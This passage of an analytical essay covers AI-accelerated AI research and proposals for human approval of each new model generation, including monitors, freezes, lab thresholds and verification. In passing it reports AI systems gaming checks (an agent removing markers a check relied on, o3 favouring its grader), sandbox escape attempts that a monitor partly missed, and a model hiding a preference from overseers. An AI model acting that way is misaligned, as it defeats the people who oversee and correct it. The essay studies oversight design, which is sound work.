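Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence. She thinks the result lines up surprisingly well with the factor of 12 in the staff polls. That seems like weak support, because Greenblatt's formula turns 12 times as much labor into a pace about 3.9 times faster, so the same poll can yield a doubling or a quadrupling of the pace, depending on which simple model is used. In all of these models, doubling the pace takes a much larger increase in labor, as Amdahl's law would suggest.

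Compute for experiments also complicates METR's 80% figure. METR ruled out faster growth only in the compute used to train models. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that once AI makes researchers faster, a company has a strong reason to give them proportionally more compute for experiments. He calculates that AI's own share of the acceleration then falls below 50%.

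A rough calculation shows how this can happen. If labor and experiment compute both double, progress also doubles, and by Greenblatt's exponents labor accounts for 55% of that gain. If labor and compute together account for only 80% of the acceleration, labor's share falls to 44%.

Whether to count the extra compute as an effect of AI depends on the purpose. Anthropic may have used it for experiments only because AI gave the researchers more to test. But a regulator who wants to slow AI development can limit experiment compute much more easily than an AI assistant's abilities, and Tadepalli says that his result favors such limits.

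### Choosing experiments well

If compute is scarce, an AI that learns more from each experiment is as useful as a bigger data center. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this ability on eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as choosing data for training a language model. The model under test only designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent did the programming. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single chip. The researchers recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, at least two on each task, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

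A model's compute multiplier measures how much less computing it needs than an expert to reach the same result. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and each of its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The best models' multipliers have doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

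The models' final results show no such acceleration. Measured by the quality of the best solution at the end, regardless of how quickly the model found it, performance has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. This is a bit like Lu's experiment with logic gates, where feedback let an agent find solutions far sooner but didn't increase the range of solutions it could find.

Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 of the models' submissions by originality. Most adjusted or combined published methods, and none contained a part that didn't already exist in the literature. The human experts didn't invent anything either, so the tasks may not have required anything new.

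The models were worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The best human researchers began by measuring how much results varied from run to run, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to see whether the result held up.

The tasks were also cleaner than most real research because the models could see a score for every attempt. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, the drop could be chance, and the experts didn't have to work without a score. Still, it suggests that the headline figure is too high for research where nobody can define success exactly at the start.

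### Other explanations and other laboratories

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a collection of short comments that a pseudonymous writer began in 2024, suggests that the acceleration may instead have come from the training used for reasoning models, which learn by reinforcement to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI's models also started to improve about twice as fast in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents for that, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's scores show no such jump until late 2025, so perhaps it got the same benefit from the same kind of training a year later.

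The two jumps also don't multiply, because each company seems to have doubled its pace only once. If AI had doubled the pace again on top of the earlier gain, the leading models would now be improving four times as fast as they were before 2024, and they aren't.

This fits METR's view that other factors played a large part in late 2025. It also weakens one argument for lasting acceleration. Scores for unreleased models make a one-time jump less likely, but nostalgebraist's explanation also predicts that the faster pace will last. Choosing between the two explanations would require knowing what Anthropic's researchers did with the extra help and which improvements came from it. METR saw evidence on the competing explanations, some of which is not public.

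Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Yet in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless a great deal changed in a few weeks, or Kavukcuoglu was using the term loosely to cover any help from AI. Statements like these are not much use for comparing companies until an outsider applies the same measure to all of the companies.

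### The skeptics and the forecasts

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that the claims about acceleration came just as Anthropic was preparing to go public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. Such claims appeal to investors, which is a good reason to want independent evidence, and the redactions make that evidence harder to get. But Anthropic can also have an incentive to report a low figure. In August, it told the public that its figure was below two, when a figure of two would have set off a warning under its own policy.

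Salvaggio also objects that the benchmarks mostly contain problems with answers that a computer can check. Companies train their models on that kind of problem, so higher scores needn't mean that models are getting better at the rest of research. He cites an experiment in which agents received the research questions from unpublished papers and the papers' human authors graded the agents' work. The agents could set up and run experiments, but when an approach failed, they didn't recognize it and start over.

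He also asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. At Anthropic, people still decide which problems to work on and which results to believe, and the improving system includes them, the chips and the company's money. By Pu and colleagues' definition, the process is recursive only if the procedure for making improvements also improves. That procedure does seem to be improving at Anthropic, but the improving system is a company with AI in it, which Yampolskiy called indirect improvement. This distinction should give an overseer only limited reassurance, because people could gradually drop out of the process without anyone announcing it.

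Forecasts of when that will happen vary widely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Cotra says that if the acceleration feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Salvaggio, expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. In a debate on November 27, the researcher Ege Erdil gave only about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will take AI past every human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

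Such dates depend heavily on the assumed growth curve. The share of work at Anthropic that Claude leads rose from about 1% to 26% in six months. If it keeps rising by 25 points every six months, it will reach 90% around December 2027. If instead the odds keep multiplying at the same rate, as they do when a new technology spreads along an S-shaped curve, it will reach 90% around February 2027. In either case, people would still be supervising at 90%. Two data points aren't enough to distinguish these curves, or to rule out one that levels off at 50% because the remaining work is harder.

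When Jaffe and Sherburn put the three-month doubling time from TasteVal into a published forecasting model, the median date for superintelligence similarly moved earlier, from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that skill grows as fast on large research projects as on small tasks with clear scores.

Skeptics have been right to distrust the most dramatic numbers, but cautious forecasts haven't been accurate either. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. If METR is roughly right, that was too low. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks as well.

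### What would warn an overseer early

The figures that get the most attention are among the least useful as warnings. Claude's share of the code can't rise much above 90%, so it will hardly change during the period that matters most. Benchmarks have a similar problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, write for METR that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

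Scores for internal models give an earlier signal than scores for released ones, because a developer may use a model for months to help build the next one before releasing it. Mowshowitz reports that adding recent internal models raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump followed by a return to the old rate of progress. Outsiders could learn a lot from the date each new model becomes available to staff, even without details of how it works.

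A company's use of compute may also change before its results do. If it moves a large part of its chips from serving customers to research, it presumably expects the research to pay off. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly publish how they divide their compute between the two and let an independent auditor confirm the figures. Anthropic has published figures for one week in July, but the check it canceled during METR's visit would have covered some of the same information.

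The most telling signs would come from the work that people still do. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests tracking how researchers divide their time, how often AI systems subvert the controls on them, and what share of research spending goes to capital instead of people. Tracking the minutes of human review per thousand lines of code would also show whether a company had cut back on review. Anthropic could also repeat its test on strong human moves with every model. At 20%, people plainly still add something. If the figure approached 50%, the company would have little reason to keep consulting them, and an overseer should want to know well before it gets that high.

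Outsiders now get such information only when companies choose to release it. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, calls these releases patchy and warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out.

None of these measures shows whether the systems doing the work can be trusted. A model could double the company's pace, lead 26% of its work and beat the experts at TasteVal while passing a hidden preference to its successor. Its results could match those of an equally capable model that did honest research.

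Faster development leaves people less time to check each model. If a new generation takes six months and a thorough audit takes two, the developers have four months to act on what they find before the next model arrives. If a generation takes three months, they have only one month. They could use AI to speed up the audit too, but then they would need to know that it audits reliably, and its speed isn't evidence of that.

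## Proposals for human approval of each new generation

*How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) proposes that, at every generation, an AI company should need human approval to create a successor model or promote one to a new role. This is one way to protect the time for checking.

They point out that the rules for nuclear power, aviation and finance have always assumed that people can understand the work, that they can keep up with it, and that someone will answer for it. An AI system that builds its own successor undermines all three assumptions. They think a moratorium, the obvious response, would require agreement from every leading developer in every major jurisdiction and a way to verify that each had stopped. They don't expect such an agreement, so they planned for development to continue.

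### How the approvals would work

The plan goes roughly like this:

1. Before the AI starts a research project, human researchers sort the actions they expect from it into risk tiers. Routine actions go ahead at full speed.
2. Actions that are harder to reverse need a written case, which people have to sign off. Examples are changes to the training process for the next model and changes to the tests that will judge it.
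3. AI monitors from two different companies check the work, and a separate system records every action and keeps a copy outside the company.
4. Any monitor can freeze a run immediately, but only a person from an outside review panel can unfreeze it.
5. Creating or promoting a successor always needs human sign-off.

The panel would report to a new government body and could do so without going through the company's board. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* similarly calls for keeping the machinery for a human veto physically and administratively outside anything the AI can write to. The Darwin Gödel Machine experiments support this, since one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that a check relied on.

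Whether the plan is workable depends mostly on the tiers. If one in a million of the billion or so agent decisions that Anthropic monitored in August had needed a written case, 12 full-time reviewers could have read the roughly 1,000 cases at two hours each. If one in 10,000 had needed a case, the company would have needed about 1,200 reviewers, which would create a lot of pressure to classify decisions as routine.

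Routine changes can also add up to a large change that nobody approved. If an agent may routinely remove up to 1% of the remaining training examples at a time, 50 removals could eliminate about 40% of them without anyone seeing a justification for the total. To prevent this, the rule would have to measure changes against the last version that people approved, much as a developer can catch slow drift by comparing each model with the original.

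The rule about freezes deliberately lets a machine stop the work instantly but allows only an outsider to restart it. That makes sense if a needless stop does much less harm than a missed one. But if each of the roughly 21,000 decisions that Anthropic's monitoring blocked in August had frozen a run, panel members would have had to clear almost 700 freezes a day, and they would soon have been clearing them without reviewing them. The monitors would therefore have to block most suspicious actions individually and freeze runs only in serious cases.

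Ginns and colleagues also admit that, unless the law required such monitoring, the second company would have to be willing to monitor a rival's research, or the first would have to be willing to allow it.

### The five hypothetical incidents

Ginns and colleagues applied the structure to five hypothetical incidents, each modeled on something AI systems have already done in experiments. They report that it would have stopped three of them before they took effect.

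A paper exercise like this is a good way to find gaps in the structure without having an accident, because the designers have to name the part that would catch each incident. They also have to say who would do what, and in which order.

It can't show how often the parts would work, because it assumes that a monitor catches whatever its designers expect it to catch. The real monitor in the UK AI Security Institute's weakest sandbox missed almost half of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts. There are also only five incidents. Even if they were a random sample of real incidents, which they aren't, three successes out of five would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

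Designers who check the parts one by one will also miss one kind of failure. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) notes that other safety-critical industries have long known that hazards can arise from interactions between components when no single component has failed. For example, even with every part working as designed, the company's own monitor might let an odd but permitted action through because a second monitor samples routine actions. If the sample misses that action, nobody checks it again, and the panel receives no report and assumes that nothing is wrong.

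A live drill would be much better evidence. A company could have a team plant violations in real research runs, without telling the monitors or the panel, and measure how many get through and how long a freeze takes. I expect the first few drills to go badly, which is a good reason to hold them early.

### Deciding what needs approval

A rule requiring human approval of every successor needs a definition of "successor". The Darwin Gödel Machine made a new agent in each of its 80 rounds, and few people would want a panel to approve every one. If a company updates the same model slightly every day, there is no obvious point where one generation ends and the next begins.

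The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* sets two conditions for recursive self-improvement. A change must make the AI system meaningfully more capable, and the improved version must then make further improvements. AlphaEvolve's rule for assigning jobs in data centers seems to fail the first condition, because it saves computing without making any model more capable. A model that finds a better training method and then uses it to train its replacement meets both.

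In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, a post for the same institute, Jackson asks how to tell routine development from recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. "Configurations" seems the right word, because using a model to answer programmers' questions is routine, but letting the same model start training runs and put the results to work is not.

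Ginns and colleagues define recursive self-improvement differently, as a system that proposes, implements, evaluates and integrates changes to itself or its successor "without human involvement". This describes what they fear, but it would be a bad trigger for a legal duty because a company could escape the duty by having someone approve the changes as a formality. Their sign-off rule avoids this problem because it applies to every successor, however many people helped build it.

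The Institute for Security and Technology expects many improvements that build on each other, in models, their tools and the way agents work together, rather than a single breakthrough. It also finds no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause.

One way to handle a gradual change is to divide it into levels. In September 2026, Duan and colleagues, a group of 35 Chinese researchers, proposed five levels in *The Last AI Built by Humans*. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) reports that they sorted 491 papers by level and put 75.4% at Levels 1 and 2 and 5.9%, or about 29 papers, at Level 5. Other researchers already use the scale to limit their claims. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), about reusable skills for robots and similar agents, places its own system at the first three levels and says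 it doesn't claim the fifth.

A different five-level scheme appears in 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, which attaches a rule to each level.

| Level | Duan and colleagues: what the AI does | 虎嗅网: what the AI does | 虎嗅网: proposed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out upgrades that people designed | Gives ordinary help with research | No extra limits |
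| 2 | Finds its own weak spots and decides how to fix them | Optimizes toward a fixed goal | Isolation and logs |
| 3 | Decides what to learn next | Proposes hypotheses and changes its structure | Limits on resources and permissions, outside tests |
| 4 | Decides how to adapt after deployment | Does most of the research and development | Special license, continuous audit |
| 5 | Redesigns the improvement process | Runs the whole loop | No unsupervised development, international evaluation |

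The second scheme also requires human approval for all major changes and splits the stages of development so that no single system can propose, test and accept a change.

The first scale measures who controls the process of improvement, which is a poor guide to danger. Hyperagents rewrite their own method of making improvements, which sounds like Level 5, but they are small programs around a language model. A company whose AI carried out thousands of human-designed upgrades would be at Level 1, but might be moving too fast for anyone to check. Duan and colleagues allow for people to set the goals, protect the tests and veto releases at Level 5, so people could still be in control even at the top level. The second scheme is more useful for a rule about approval, although somebody would still have to decide when help with research becomes "most of" it.

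### What the laboratories have adopted

The largest laboratories use thresholds instead of levels. The Rundown AI summarizes three of them:

- OpenAI puts fully automated AI research at its Critical threshold. One sign would be a sustained series of model generations that each take a fifth as long as equivalent work did in 2024. The policy then calls for a halt to further development until the company has defined suitable safeguards and security controls.
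- Anthropic's policy from July sets its threshold at replacing all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or at sharply accelerating development through automation. The company plans security research and comprehensive logs of its internal AI development, and admits that the threshold has been hard to apply.
- Google DeepMind's threshold is the full automation of a Google team that works on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable total cost.

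The cost conditions are strange. If an AI could do all the work of such a team but cost three times as much, Google DeepMind's threshold would not apply. Yet a company in a close race might pay that much for a second team that works around the clock.

On November 10, five days after METR published its estimate of a twofold speedup, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Anthropic's policy counts a speedup that the company either observes or expects. The filing cited what the company expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not what it had observed from current models.

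An expected speedup is a sensible trigger because a company that waits for a clear measurement may act a generation too late. It also avoids arguments over whether a factor of 1.97 counts as two. But Anthropic could declare the threshold met with little disruption, because logs and security research don't stop anyone's work. If meeting it required a halt, the company would have a much stronger reason to conclude that the speedup fell just short of two. OpenAI's policy does call for a halt, but the sign it uses is a fivefold speedup, far more than a doubling.

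OpenAI has since begun requiring a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) introduces safety cases, which are arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case might argue that a model can't get out of its test environment, that monitors would notice if it tried, and that the company could shut it down in time. Reviewers can challenge each claim separately, which is much easier than judging overall whether the model seems safe.

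OpenAI's reviews differ from the plan by Ginns and colleagues mainly in when they start. OpenAI's begin when a model is about to leave research, whereas the plan also covers the model's creation. This matters because a model can cause trouble while still in research. For example, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for eleven days from September 20 because a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

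Reviewers also need to be able to refuse approval. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) observed that AI companies had largely written their own risk thresholds and were starting to approach them, so people would have to learn to refuse releases. Refusing a release may now come too late to affect the next generation, because an unreleased model can already help build it.

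### Limits beyond a single company

A company that refuses to approve its next AI system may fall behind its competitors. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Several proposals would therefore bind more than one company. According to Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, people call a deliberate slowdown "pacing", and the biggest question in that debate is whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI.

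Anthropic says it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several well-funded laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on each other. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. The company thinks one laboratory could pause immediately, but that this would accomplish much less because it would mostly change which laboratory leads.

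The hard part of requiring approval is checking that companies comply. Training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and use equipment that has many other purposes, and a company that secretly continues could take the lead. Suppose a company values the lead at 10, but would forfeit it and lose a further 5 if caught. Cheating is then worthwhile on average unless the chance of getting caught is above two thirds. If the company would lose 40 instead, any chance above 20% is enough to deter it. Heavy penalties can therefore make up for some weakness in detection, provided that everyone believes they will be imposed.

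Anthropic cites the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a precedent, but adds that such systems took decades to build. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, wants CAISI, a federal AI center, to lead a consortium with industry to develop and deploy verification technology.

OpenAI's leaders have suggested a series of limits instead of a stop. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. This would be a sort of sign-off by ability instead of by generation, so it avoids the problem of deciding what counts as a successor. The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

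$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

Here *N* is the number of words in the test and *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability the model assigned to the actual word in position *i*. If the model assigns one word a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. A better predictor has a lower perplexity, so the limit would be a minimum.

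Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied within days in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on the idea, but he had three objections:

- Perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable.
- It is easy to game.
- A limit on it would push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning.

To illustrate the second objection, a model that always gives the right word a probability of 90% has a perplexity of about 1.1. If the company adds a last step that lowers every 90% to 60%, the perplexity rises to about 1.7, although the model still ranks the same word first and is just as capable. The third objection, which may be the most serious, is that reinforcement learning can make a model a better agent without making it a better predictor of text. It is also the kind of training in which later versions of OpenAI's o3 sided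 more often with their grader, so a badly chosen limit could make successors harder to trust while appearing to hold them back.

Governments could set limits too. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress with one Republican backer. It would:

- create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models
- place government evaluators inside AI companies
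- make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties
- let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

Most of these measures would take 18 months to start. In that time, three new generations would arrive if each took six months, or six if each took three months.

### Whether a signature means anything

One objection to all these approvals is that the person who signs may be unable to tell a good safety case from a bad one, in which case the signature adds no assurance that the new machine is safe.

 

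One proposed red line would bar any AI from improving itself without explicit human approval, but *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) concedes that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear.

Futurium's *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, an opinion post on a European Commission website, argues that in practice people already fail to act as a final check on AI. Its example is lawyers at Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading law firm, who filed briefs citing cases that an AI had made up. The example probably understates the difficulty of reviewing a new model, because the lawyers could have looked up every case, while a model's reviewer may have no comparable way to check it.

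Some arithmetic shows how little a signature can be worth. Suppose that 5% of proposed successors have a serious fault, and that reviewers approve 99% of the sound ones and 95% of the faulty ones. The chance that an approved successor is faulty is then

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.95 \times 0.99} \approx 4.8\%$$

which is hardly better than 5%. If the reviewers instead rejected 60% of the faulty ones and 5% of the sound ones, the figure would be about 2.2%. A company could find out which kind of reviewers it has by slipping in written cases with known flaws and counting how many they reject. Without such a count, an approval rate of 99% could mean excellent models or inattentive reviewers.

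One reply is that requiring approval slows development even if the reviewers are no good. Suppose the first generation takes 12 months to develop and each later one takes half as long as the last. Without reviews, any number of generations would take no more than 24 months in total. If each generation also has to wait a month for approval, only three will be finished after 24 months, and twelve after 36. However fast the machines become, they can never get through more than one generation a month. Ginns and colleagues mean this when they call a person at every generation boundary a brake on the loop.

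Requiring approval delays each generation, and this benefit doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. But a company could respond by making larger improvements in each generation, which would be harder to assess. And a month's delay is useful only if someone uses it to run tests that might change the decision.

The other reply is that a signature makes somebody responsible. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* (2026) argues that people wrongly blame complexity when nobody can govern a self-improving system. Leaving out human approval, or letting a model deploy its own code changes without a second party's agreement, is a design choice. A company's directors might have to answer for that choice under Caremark, US case law on directors' duty to oversee their company. The article suggests that an ordinary logistics firm with a self-rewriting routing agent might make a cleaner test case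 than a famous AI laboratory.

Responsibility can also fall on the wrong person. The phrase "liability laundering" in the Futurium title fits an arrangement in which a junior reviewer approves a model they can't assess and takes the blame if it goes wrong, while the people who wanted the model continue as before. Responsibility makes people more careful only if they can refuse without losing their jobs, which is a good argument for an outside panel. 虎嗅网 also proposes liability insurance matched to each level. An insurer that couldn't judge a model would at least have a reason to charge a lot to cover it, although no payout would make up for a loss of control over AI.

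A conscientious reviewer would have to refuse any case they couldn't follow. As models improved, there would be more such cases, until the company had in effect paused on its own. Ginns and colleagues wanted a plan that didn't depend on a moratorium, but conscientious sign-off could turn into one. Competitors without the rule would then pull ahead, so the pressure to approve cases would grow as reviewers understood less of them.
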